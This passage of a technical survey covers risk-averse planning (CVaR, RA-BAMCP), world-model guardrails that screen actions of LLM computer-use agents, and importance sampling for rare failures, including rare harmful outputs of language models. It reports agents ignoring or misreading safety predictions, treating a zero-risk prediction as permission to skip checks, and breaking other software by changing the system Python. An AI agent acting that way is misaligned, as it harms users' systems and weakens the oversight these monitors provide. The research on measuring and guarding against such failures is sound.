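1/11 × 12/22 × 23/33 × 34/44 × 45/55 × 56/66 ≈ 1.9%

An agent that uses the average win rate instead computes (1/11)⁶, or about 6 in 10 million. The average is correct for any single bet, but this calculation is wrong for six because the bets aren't independent: they all depend on the same unknown win rate.

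If the agent bets 1 every time, its mean final sum is 14.9 under either calculation. At α = 0.03, the averaged model gives a CVaR of 11.1, which makes betting look better than keeping the original 10, but the full belief gives a CVaR of 4.8.

### Planning with a belief

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process avoids this mistake by making the history of the episode part of the state. The history determines the agent's belief through Bayes' rule, and the belief determines the probability of each next state:

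P(s′ | s, h, a) = average of T(s′ | s, a) over the possible models T, weighted by their probability given the history h

The planner can then account for what the agent will learn and how it will respond. In Rigter and colleagues' second test problem, a car has to cross a road network. A section of highway takes 1, 2 or 18 units of time, and a section of lane takes 7 or 8. Before the trip, the agent estimates a 17% chance that a highway section will be slow, taking 18 units. The average is then 4.25 units for a highway section and 7.2 for a lane section. After one slow section, the chance of another rises to 41% and the highway average to 8.3, so the car should switch to lanes, but a planner that ignores learning would still use the 4.25 average.

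The drawback is that even the betting game, with up to five possible bets and two results at each of six stages, has up to a million histories.

### CVaR as a game against an adversary

RA-BAMCP, the algorithm that Rigter and colleagues propose, uses another way of writing CVaR, called its dual form:

CVaR = min over ξ of E[ξG], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Here an adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor ξ of at most 1/α, keeping the total probability at 1, to make the average return as low as possible. In the first example of risk measures, the returns were −100, 0 and 10, with probabilities 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90. At α = 0.05, the largest factor is 20. The adversary raises the probability of −100 to 0.4 and the probability of 0 to 0.6, and lowers the probability of 10 to zero. The average return is then −40, which equals the CVaR found before.

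When the model is uncertain, the adversary can change the probabilities of the models as well as those of the chance events within them. Rigter and colleagues prove that the product of the factors by which it multiplies these probabilities along any path can be at most 1/α. Suppose an action never fails in a model with 90% probability, and fails 20% of the time in a model with 10% probability. A failure returns −100 and anything else returns 0. With a budget of 1/α = 20, the adversary can make the second model certain, which uses a factor of 10, and then double its failure rate to 40%. The CVaR is again −40.

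*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* explains that robust planners usually maximise the expected return in the worst model of a set. Such a planner would score this action −20 whether the bad model had a probability of 10% or one in a million. This suits a designer who cannot assign probabilities to the models, but it can make the agent give up a lot of reward because of a very unlikely model. It also averages over the random outcomes within each model, which is why −20 is less pessimistic than the CVaR here.

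### How RA-BAMCP searches

RA-BAMCP runs Monte Carlo tree search on the game between the agent and the adversary. The state includes a number y, which starts at α and records how much of its budget the adversary has left. The adversary's next factors can be at most 1/y. Each simulation passes through three kinds of node in turn:

1. At an agent node, the search picks the action with the highest average return plus the usual UCT bonus.
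2. At an adversary node, it picks the set of factors with the lowest average return minus a similar bonus.
3. At a chance node, it computes the belief from the history, multiplies the resulting probabilities by the adversary's factors and draws the next state. It then multiplies y by the factor for that state.

At the edge of the tree, the agent follows a policy computed in advance from the averaged model, and the adversary chooses at random. The search then carries the return back up the tree as usual.

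In the betting game at α = 0.03, the adversary can multiply the probability of losing the first bet by 11, which makes the loss certain and raises y to 0.33. It can then make the second and third losses certain and the fourth 89% likely. This raises y to 1, and the adversary can no longer change the odds. Against the averaged model at the same α, it can make one loss certain and a second 28% likely.

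The adversary can choose from infinitely many sets of factors, so the search adds them gradually, using progressive widening. An adversary node gets a new set only when its number of visits, raised to the power 0.2, is at least the number of sets it already has. The node gets its third set after 32 visits, its fourth after 243 and its eleventh after 100,000.

With so few sets, it matters which ones the search adds. RA-BAMCP picks the first at random and the rest by Bayesian optimisation. It fits a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to the average returns of the sets it has tried. The model predicts a return μ and an uncertainty σ for each untried set, and the search adds the set with the lowest μ − 2σ. Rigter and colleagues prove that a version of this method eventually finds a nearly optimal set with high probability, but the proof concerns the limit of infinitely many sets,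 so it offers little assurance for a search with only eleven sets.

A small computing budget tends to make actions look safer than they are, because the adversary may not have found its best move. Rigter and colleagues tested a version that added sets at random instead of by Bayesian optimisation, giving it twice as many simulations to keep computing time similar. In all four comparisons, the agent earned a higher mean and a lower CVaR with the random version. The largest difference was in the navigation problem at α = 0.03, where the CVaR fell from 23.5 to 16.1 and the mean rose from 29.6 to 36.9.

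### Results over 2,000 episodes

RA-BAMCP ran 100,000 simulations before the first action of each episode and 25,000 before every later one. Rigter and colleagues compared it with four other methods:

- Value iteration, which computes the values of all states in advance, applied to the full belief.
- Value iteration applied to the averaged model.
- A policy gradient method, which trains a policy by adjusting its parameters to raise the CVaR in simulated episodes.
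- BAMCP, an earlier tree search that keeps a belief over models but maximises the mean.

The table gives the CVaR of the returns at the α each risk-averse method used for planning, with the mean in brackets. In the navigation problem, the return is 80 for arriving, minus the time taken.

| Problem | RA-BAMCP | Value iteration, full belief | Value iteration, averaged model | Policy gradient | BAMCP |
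|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, α = 0.03 | 9.98 (10.00) | 10.00 (10.00) | 0.00 (15.72) | 2.90 (27.34) | 0.00 (59.36) |
| Betting, α = 0.2 | 20.09 (46.84) | 20.77 (44.15) | 19.33 (39.86) | 19.85 (46.65) | 17.07 (59.36) |
| Navigation, α = 0.03 | 23.51 (29.56) | too slow to run | 20.65 (30.13) | 23.92 (28.97) | 5.56 (50.16) |
| Navigation, α = 0.2 | 27.76 (38.33) | too slow to run | 20.42 (36.64) | 24.70 (49.67) | 21.46 (50.16) |

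The first row is the clearest evidence against averaging. The planner that used the averaged model optimised for the worst 3% of episodes but lost all its money in them. RA-BAMCP scored almost 10 because it hardly ever bet, which is the right policy for this α. At α = 0.2, the standard errors in the betting game are about 1, so the four risk-averse methods are too close to rank.

The navigation results at α = 0.2 are more informative. In the worst fifth of trips, the risk-averse planner with the averaged model did no better than BAMCP, which ignored risk but learned during the trip. RA-BAMCP did clearly better than both, but its average trip was longer. Assuming the car always arrived, RA-BAMCP's worst fifth of trips took 52 units of time instead of BAMCP's 59, while its average trip took 42 instead of 30. The policy gradient method improved the worst fifth by about half as much with almost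 no increase in average trip time, so a designer who cared about both measures might prefer it.

In the betting game at α = 0.03, RA-BAMCP took 17.9 seconds per episode. This covers only the simulations and leaves out the 62 seconds of value iteration on the averaged model, which produced the policy RA-BAMCP uses at the edge of the tree. Value iteration on the full belief took 8,620 seconds, but it runs only once and its solution works for every later episode. After about 480 episodes, RA-BAMCP has used more computation. It is therefore a good choice for an agent that faces a problem once or a few times, but not for one that will face the same problem thousands of times.

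### A flaw in the game

RA-BAMCP extends a method for known models that many researchers believed would find the best CVaR policy. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved that the method can fail to find it, however finely the planner divides the values of y. They list Rigter and colleagues' RA-BAMCP among the affected algorithms.

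A small example shows the problem. A coin toss either pays the agent 5 or leads to a choice between a certain 4 and a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. At α = 0.5, planning to take the 4 has a CVaR of 4 and planning to gamble has a CVaR of 2.5. In the game, however, the agent knows y when it chooses, so it can respond to what the adversary has done. If the adversary makes the choice certain to come up, y rises to 1 and the agent gambles, for an average of 5. The adversary does best by giving the choice a probability of 5/6, and the value of the game is then

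5/6 × 4 + 1/6 × 5 = 4.17

No policy achieves this in reality, because there is no real adversary to respond to. At that value of y, the 4 and the gamble also have equal value in the game, so an agent that chose by those values might gamble.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) shows that this method sometimes overestimates a policy's true CVaR and never underestimates it. The error again makes the policy look safer than it is, and more computation doesn't remove it. Hau and colleagues note that methods that track the accumulated reward instead of y don't have this problem, although they have a larger range of states to cover.

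The flaw does not invalidate the experiments, since Rigter and colleagues measured CVaR from the returns the agents actually received. But value iteration on the full belief, which RA-BAMCP came close to matching in the betting game, has the same flaw, so it is a weaker reference point.

### Outcomes that no model contains

For each test episode, Rigter and colleagues drew the true model from the agent's initial belief, so the agent's uncertainty was exactly right. No designer can count on this. The experiments show that RA-BAMCP makes good use of a correct belief, but they don't test how it performs when the belief is wrong.

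RA-BAMCP also restricts the beliefs a designer can use, because it needs the exact probabilities at each node to work out which factors the adversary may use. BAMCP avoids computing beliefs inside the tree by drawing one model at the start of each simulation and keeping it to the end. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that RA-BAMCP's requirement rules out complex beliefs, and that the growth in the number of histories limits the size of problem it can handle.

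A more serious problem arises when every model leaves out a possible outcome. The navigation belief allows three durations for each section of road, the longest being 18. If a bridge has collapsed, the true duration may be 100, but the belief gives this a probability of zero. Godbout and Durand point out that the adversary can only change probabilities that are already above zero. Lowering α doesn't help, because a probability of zero stays zero even when multiplied by 1,000.

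The margin in W-MCTS lets outcomes shift within a distance the designer sets, so it can cover some missing outcomes. A designer could instead add a catch-all outcome to the belief. For example, adding a duration of 100 with a 0.4% chance would raise the average duration of a highway section in its worst 3% of cases from 18 to 29. This would make the agent more cautious, but the designer would be guessing both the duration and the chance of the added outcome.

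### Learned simulators

Nobody can write down a belief over all the ways a web browser or an operating system might respond to an action, but developers can train a world model to predict the results of actions from data. Reinforcement learning researchers have trained policies on such predictions since at least 2018, and language models now make them for agents that use computers. ToolEmu (2023) used a language model to imitate the software tools an agent calls, so that developers could look for dangerous behaviour without running the real tools. According to Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) in *SafePred*, WebDreamer (2024) predicts the web pages that would follow an action and uses the predictions to filter the agent's options. In *R-WoM* (2025), the world model predicts several steps ahead for each candidate action, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated reward.

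*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that errors can accumulate over a predicted sequence. If each step had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a ten-step prediction would be entirely right about 60% of the time. The survey adds that planning can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. More planning can make this worse, because searching more actions raises the chance of finding one that the model wrongly rates as good.

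#### Predicting risk before acting

SafePred uses a language model to check the actions of a computer-using agent. In one example, an agent changes the system's version of Python to get a project running. The project works, but other programs that depend on the old version break, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the system.

For each candidate action, the world model receives the current screen, the task, the recent steps and a list of safety rules. It describes the immediate result and the likely effect on the rest of the task, then lists the rules that the action would break. A fixed formula turns this list into a risk score. The agent chooses among the actions whose scores are below a threshold. If no action qualifies, the agent receives an explanation and proposes new actions. Chen and colleagues avoid long step-by-step predictions because they consider them unreliable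 in this setting.

They report safety of more than 97.6% on two benchmarks. That figure measures the behaviour of the whole system, not how often the predictions were right. The risk score depends only on which rules the model predicts the action will break, so it isn't a probability, and a likely violation can get the same score as an unlikely one.

#### How accurate the predictions are

Direct tests of risk prediction have given much worse results. *WebGuard* (2025) asked language models to classify actions on websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. They classified less than 60% of actions correctly and recognised less than 60% of the high-risk ones. The paper says a guardrail should catch nearly all high-risk actions. Even a model that caught 60% of them would, when faced with three, miss at least one 78% of the time if its misses were independent.

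Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven newer models on recorded episodes of office and household tasks. The models had to predict whether the current action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. Many had fairly high accuracy but missed a large share of the risky actions. This can happen when risky actions are uncommon. If 5% of actions are risky, a model that labels every action safe is 95% accurate.

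Several models recognised fewer risks when they looked beyond the current action, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed. Step-by-step prediction did not solve this problem. When Qwen3.5-27B predicted the sixth action with the full safety rules, working through the intermediate steps was more accurate than judging directly but caught fewer risks. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to predict how an agent's environment changes, still performed comparatively well when predicting further ahead.

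Each recording in these tests contains only one of the possible futures, so a warning about an accident that could have happened but didn't counts as a false alarm. The scores therefore measure how well a model predicts what happened, but a risk estimate should also cover what could have happened.

#### Whether predictions lead to safer actions

Zhao and colleagues also ran four agents with and without a guardrail that blocked actions when the world model predicted a violation. The office scores run from 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

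| Agent's model | Office safety: without → with guardrail | Office task completion | Household safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guardrail improved safety for all four agents in the office tasks but for only one in the household tasks. It also increased the number of tokens (the units of text a language model processes) by a factor of about 6.3 in the office tasks and 3.2 in the household tasks.

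Predictions had less consistent effects when they were shown to the agents but not used to block actions. In the office tasks, agents asked for a prediction in 25% to 47% of episodes. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but seldom from an unsafe one to a safe one. Some treated a prediction of zero risk as permission to go ahead without further checks. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested the same kind of optional simulation, and Zhao and colleagues cite its finding that agents often ignored the simulator or misread its predictions.

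Safety scores can improve even when the predictions aren't useful. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictions for Qwen3.5-27B, so that the guardrail blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be dangerous, the office safety score rose to 90.1. Task completion fell to 13.7, which suggests that the agent was safe mainly because it did very little.

In another test, they replaced the predictions with the actual result of each action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, which suggests that predicting the next step more accurately would not have helped much. The copy showed only what one action did, and an action that looks safe after one step can still lead to trouble later.

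All these systems rely on one world model at a time, and in Zhao and colleagues' main experiments the same language model both proposed the actions and predicted their results. If the model misses a danger when it proposes an action, it may also miss it when it predicts the result. Using a different model for the predictions did not obviously help. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, its own predictions raised the office safety score by 8.3 points, while predictions from two other models raised it by 2.7 and 3.7. The agent's score without any predictions varied by 2 points between runs, so the smaller gains are weak evidence that the other models' predictions helped.

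These guardrails also do not estimate a distribution of outcomes, because they make one judgement about each action. Estimating the tail of a distribution would require predicting many futures. In the office tasks, the guardrail added about 716,000 tokens per task. If token use grew in proportion to the number of futures, sampling 100 futures for each check would add about 72 million tokens per task. Even if the world model predicted failures at the right rate, a sample of 100 would still miss a 1-in-1,000 failure about 90% of the time.

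## Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

An agent that simulates events at their natural frequency uses most of its computation on futures in which nothing goes wrong. If it controls the random events in its simulator, it can make the dangerous ones more common, so that failures occur often, and then correct its risk estimate for the changed frequencies.

### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the natural probability of a simulated future x, and let F(x) be 1 if that future ends in failure and 0 otherwise. For any other distribution q that covers the failures,

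P(failure) = Σ p(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) × (p(x) / q(x)) × F(x)

The last sum is an average over futures drawn from q, the proposal distribution. The agent can therefore estimate it by simulating futures from q, scoring each failure as p(x)/q(x) and each success as zero, and averaging the scores. This method is called importance sampling. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, as long as q gives some probability to every future in which the action fails.

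Suppose an action fails only if four independent faults occur together, each with probability 0.1. The failure probability is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. If the simulator produces each fault with probability 0.5 instead, 6.25% of rollouts fail. Each failure has a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁴ = 0.0016, so the weighted failure rate is 0.0625 × 0.0016 = 0.0001, the same as the original probability.

The variance of one weighted result is 0.0625 × 0.0016² − 0.0001² = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, while the variance of one plain result is about 10⁻⁴, so the agent needs about 670 times fewer rollouts for the same accuracy. The table shows how this reduction depends on the proposal.

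| Probability of each fault in the simulator | Share of rollouts that fail | Weight of each failure | Rollouts for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (natural) | 0.01% | 1 | 999,900 |
| 0.3 | 0.81% | 0.012 | 12,246 |
| 0.5 | 6.25% | 0.0016 | 1,500 |
| 0.8 | 41% | 0.00024 | 144 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0001 | 1 |

In the last row, every rollout fails and has the same weight, so a single rollout gives the exact failure probability. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains that the ideal proposal simulates only failures, each in proportion to its natural probability. The formula for this proposal contains the unknown failure probability, so practical methods can only approximate the proposal.

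The same weights also work for CVaR, because its optimisation form contains an ordinary expectation. They are less suitable for average reward. With the fault probabilities set to 0.5, the squared weights average about 7, so estimating a reward that does not depend on the faults would take at least seven times as many rollouts as usual. An agent that must estimate both reward and risk should keep some plain rollouts for the reward.

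### The cross-entropy method

In the four-fault example, the designer knows which events are dangerous. When nobody knows, the agent can use adaptive importance sampling, which improves the proposal as results come in. Corso and colleagues build on a version called the cross-entropy method, which repeats four steps:

1. Run a batch of rollouts from the current proposal.
2. Sort them by how close they came to failure.
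3. Select the worst few per cent, or all the real failures if there are more of those.
4. Change the proposal so that it produces rollouts like the selected ones as often as possible, weighting each by p(x)/q(x).

In the four-fault example, the agent could sort rollouts by their number of faults. At natural frequencies, about 5% of rollouts have two or more faults, and each fault is present in 52% of those. The second batch uses a probability of 0.52 for each fault, so about 7% of its rollouts have all four and are real failures. Because every fault is present in all of these failures, the third proposal gives each fault a probability of 1.

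This works because the number of faults shows how close a rollout came to failing. If the simulator reported only success or failure, a first batch of 1,000 rollouts would contain no failure about 90% of the time, and the agent would have nothing to sort the rollouts by.

### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, faced this difficulty with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. After 300,000 rollouts of training, it fell only once in about 110,000 rollouts. They therefore used data from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often, to train a neural network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.

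To find a failure, the agent draws many starting conditions and runs the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure probability, it draws each starting condition in proportion to its natural probability times the square root of its predicted risk, and weights the results. The predictor only has to rank the starting conditions well. If its predictions are all 100 times too high, the sampling probabilities stay the same.

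The square root matters because the rest of the rollout is still random. Suppose 90% of tracks are easy, with a crash probability of 0.0001, and 10% are hard, with a crash probability of 0.01. The hard tracks cause 92% of crashes, but the square-root rule gives them only 53% of the rollouts. With this split, about a third as many rollouts are needed as with plain sampling. Giving the hard tracks 92% of the rollouts would save no rollouts, because each rare crash on an easy track would have a weight of about 11.

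Uesato and colleagues tested the method on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car. For the car, the starting condition was the shape of the track. The search results are for the median of five agents.

| Task | Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Plain sampling | 1,000 rollouts | 110,000 rollouts |
| Find one failure | Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the probability to within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | Plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
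| Estimate the probability to within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | Failure predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The median saving in the search was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid, but the saving in estimation was only 14-fold and 34-fold. Estimation saved less because it has to cover every way of failing, while a search can go straight to the most dangerous starting conditions and stop at the first failure. When Uesato and colleagues included the time needed to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

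The method assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its weaker versions, but training may have removed the old failures and left others. A simpler search, which reran the starting conditions that had led to failures in training, found no failures in one of the five humanoid agents.

### Steering every step

Uesato and colleagues control only the starting conditions, but a crash at an intersection may depend on what another driver does several seconds later. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE), which steers the simulator's random events at every step. APE's adversary only chooses which futures to simulate, and the weights correct for its choices, whereas the adversary in RA-BAMCP makes bad outcomes more likely in order to calculate CVaR.

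APE keeps an estimate v(s) of the probability of failure from each state. After an event takes the simulator from s to s′, it updates the estimate:

v(s) ← (1 − η) v(s) + η × (p/q) × [ F + v(s′) ]

Here η is a small step size, p and q are the event's natural and current probabilities, and F is 1 if the step ended in failure. A finished rollout has no further risk, so v(s′) is then zero. APE also moves the event's probability toward

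p × [ F + v(s′) ] / v(s)

with a small minimum so that no weight becomes too large. For example, suppose the failure probability is 0.001 in the current state. If an event with natural probability 0.05 leads to a state where the failure probability is 0.015, APE raises the event's probability to 0.75.

With the correct v, this gives the ideal proposal. Each step has a weight of v(s)/v(s′), so the weights of successive steps cancel. A rollout that passes through s₀, s₁ and s₂ and then fails has a total weight of

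v(s₀)/v(s₁) × v(s₁)/v(s₂) × v(s₂)/1 = v(s₀)

Every rollout then fails and has a weight equal to the failure probability. Xu and colleagues prove that APE converges to this proposal when it can store a value for every state. For larger problems, they approximate v with a Gaussian process and the proposal with a neural network, and the proof no longer applies.

In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.004, APE's estimate converged after 552 episodes, while plain sampling needed 19,306. APE's episodes were longer, but it still used only about one-ninth as many simulated steps. In an intersection where the car crashed 1.7 times per million episodes, the approximate version of APE converged within about 1,000 episodes. Plain sampling would need 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

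However, the intersection estimates were imprecise. Over five runs they averaged 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard deviation of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate from any single run could be several times too high or too low. In a lunar-landing task with a failure probability of 0.0013, plain sampling had a standard deviation about a third of APE's. APE is therefore most useful when failures are too rare for plain sampling to find.

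Corso and colleagues extend the cross-entropy method in a similar way, with a neural network that chooses the random events according to the current state. They tested it on a controller that balances a pendulum against random forces and fails about twice in 100,000 rollouts. With 50,000 rollouts, plain sampling would produce about one failure, and its estimates were off by about 100% on average, compared with about 10% for the best version of the new method. Plain sampling would need roughly two million rollouts for similar accuracy.

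Later work applies importance sampling to other problems. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) deals with simulators that take a lot of computation to run, and guides the sampling with an approximate model that takes less. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with adaptive exploration to certify starting states as safe.

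### When the search misses a kind of failure

Corso and colleagues' pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. With continuous forces and a single proposal, their method usually learned only one of these failures, and its estimates were about half the true probability. The errors averaged 51% with a standard deviation of only 2%, so an agent that judged accuracy by the agreement between repeated runs would have wrongly trusted the estimates.

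In the four-fault example, suppose the action also fails whenever a sensor glitch occurs, and the glitch has probability 0.0003, so the true failure probability is about 0.0004. If the proposal has adapted until all four faults are certain, every rollout ends in failure and has a weight of 0.0001. The agent then estimates 0.0001 with no visible error, because it never simulates a future in which the glitch alone causes the failure.

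Finding many failures doesn't prevent this. In Xu and colleagues' intersections, a version of the cross-entropy method produced crashes more often than APE did, yet its estimates were close to zero. Xu and colleagues suspect it concentrated on only some of the ways to crash. In the harder intersection, its root-mean-square error was 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, the same as for an estimate of exactly zero, while APE's was 3.1 × 10⁻⁶. By that measure, an estimate of zero is better than APE's, even though APE at least gets the order of magnitude right.

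The usual remedy is to mix several proposals. In the glitch example, the agent could draw half of its rollouts from the proposal with each fault at 0.5, and the other half from one that raises the glitch to 0.5 and leaves the faults alone. It then weights each failure by

p(x) / ( ½ q₁(x) + ½ q₂(x) )

With 1,500 rollouts in total, the relative error is about 5%. When Corso and colleagues used two proposals for the continuous pendulum, each specialised in one direction, the average error fell from 51% to 10%. The agent has to choose the number of proposals without knowing how many ways there are to fail.

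The agent can also include the natural distribution in the mixture. If half of the rollouts come from it, no weight can exceed 2. The agent can still miss failures that are rare under both parts of the mixture. Corso and colleagues found that mixing in the natural distribution did not help, probably because theirs never produced a failure. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) studies a robot policy that fails about once in 2,800 rollouts, and also uses a mixture to keep every scenario possible.

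Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling in parallel and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the computation and protects against missing a common failure, but not a rare one.

*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) searches among the inputs to a normalizing flow, a reversible neural network that turns simple random numbers into realistic scenarios, rather than among the scenarios themselves. When failures form separate groups, a simple proposal over scenarios wastes many samples on the safe region between them. A proposal over the random numbers can cover these groups with fewer wasted samples. The paper reports better performance in tests that include autonomous racing and aircraft ground-collision avoidance.

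### Small errors over long rollouts

The weight of a whole rollout is the product of the weights at each step, so small mismatches build up. Innes and Ramamoorthy compared their learned proposal for the braking car with a naive one in which the detector missed the obstacle half the time. The naive proposal caused crashes in 77 of 100 rollouts but gave a crash probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸. With 1,000 rollouts, its estimate rose to about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The learned proposal caused crashes in only 52 of 100 rollouts, but it gave the earlier, much higher estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

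The naive proposal tends to produce crashes with far more misses than necessary. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the real detector misses 1% of images and a crash requires twenty misses in a row. A typical naive rollout of 100 images has about 50 misses, so its weight is about 10⁻⁷⁰. A crash with only the twenty necessary misses has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁰, but the naive proposal almost never produces one. The few rollouts with the largest weights therefore determine the estimate, which stays far too low until the proposal produces a crash with few unnecessary misses.

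The learned proposal avoids most of this by leaving the detector almost unchanged while the cars are far apart and making it miss more often only as they get close. Learning such a proposal is hard when a few rollouts have nearly all the weight, so Innes and Ramamoorthy raise each weight to the power 0.1 during learning. This shrinks the ratio between weights of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁷⁰ from 10⁶⁰ to 10⁶. The final estimate uses the original weights. Nobody can check that estimate against plain sampling, so its accuracy is unknown.

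### Extrapolating from less extreme events

If the agent cannot find any failures, importance sampling gives an estimate of zero. Multilevel splitting makes the search easier by dividing a rare event into a series of more common ones. For a car, these could be gaps of less than 10 metres, then less than 5, and so on down to a collision:

P(collision) = P(gap < 10) × P(gap < 5, given gap < 10) × … × P(collision, given the last gap)

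At each level, the agent keeps the rollouts that came close enough to failure, copies them and varies the copies at random. This could split a failure probability of one in a million into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. With 1,000 rollouts per level, the relative error of the estimate would be about 23% under ideal conditions, while 6,000 plain rollouts would almost certainly contain no failure. Innes and Ramamoorthy point out that varying every rollout at every level takes too long when the simulator is slow.

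*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines such levels with adaptive importance sampling for systems that can fail in several ways. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also uses successive levels to estimate how often random prompts lead to severe behaviour in language models. Its estimates agree closely with plain sampling where both methods were practical, but the paper does not claim that they are accurate for rarer behaviour.

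#### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with extrapolation on three small language models. They used each method to estimate how often random text would make a model choose a particular next token, for tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured the true values with about 4.3 billion samples and gave each method 65,536 runs of the model.

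Their main extrapolation method works on the model's internal activations, the numbers from which the model computes its output. It splits the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and none of the original runs has to produce the rare output. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

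Importance sampling did better overall than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that trigger the output. Many of the methods they tested often returned zero, so they adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) criticize this adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* because nobody would have the true probabilities in real use.

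Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs, while assuming independence mainly leads to overestimates. They apply multilevel splitting to the activations. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the best earlier one on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the method that assumes independence could do best. That method might reasonably suit an agent that has to avoid disasters, although a large enough bias would make the agent reject good actions.

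#### Forecasting the worst case

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask how a model will behave over far more queries than developers can test. They estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful response, even if none has occurred. If p is the highest probability among n queries, extreme-value theory suggests that −ln(−ln p) rises roughly linearly with ln n. They fit a line to the ten riskiest test queries and extend it to larger n.

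Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The line then predicts 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

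They also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a budget on a cheap or an expensive model for generating attacks. Their choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

An agent could apply the same method to road scenarios if it could estimate the chance of a crash in each one. But extrapolation works only if the extreme cases continue the pattern of the milder ones. The dangerous action from the earlier examples returns either 10 or −90, and a sample containing only 10s gives no sign that −90 is possible. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which would not hold if an attacker adapted their queries.

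### Comparing candidate actions

These methods mostly evaluate one policy at a time. To compare candidate actions, an agent can fix the first action, let its usual policy choose the rest, and estimate the failure probability for each action. Each action may need its own proposal distribution, since different actions, such as braking and overtaking, fail in different ways.

This takes a lot of computation when there are many actions. Innes and Ramamoorthy used 1,000 rollouts to learn their proposal and 100 for the final estimate. Doing this for ten actions would take 11,000 rollouts, more than the budget of 10,000 in the earlier examples. Corso and colleagues used 50,000 rollouts per estimate, so ten actions would take 500,000.

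The agent can share some of the work across actions. If it follows the same policy after every first action, APE's v(s) doesn't depend on which action led to s, so the agent can average v over the states that each action leads to next. A failure predictor could also take the first action as an input, just as Uesato and colleagues' predictor takes the stage of training. Sharing saves little work if the actions lead to very different situations.

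A few plain rollouts of each action can also rule out the ones that fail often. The speed of a failure search is a poor substitute for this test, because a search can find even rare failures quickly. Uesato and colleagues' five humanoid agents failed between once in 60,000 and once in 180,000 rollouts, yet the search found failures in all of them within 56 rollouts on average.

Uesato and colleagues tested the comparison on 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. Plain sampling found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. With the failure predictor, the researchers quickly found failures in the weak versions and chose a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with plain sampling.

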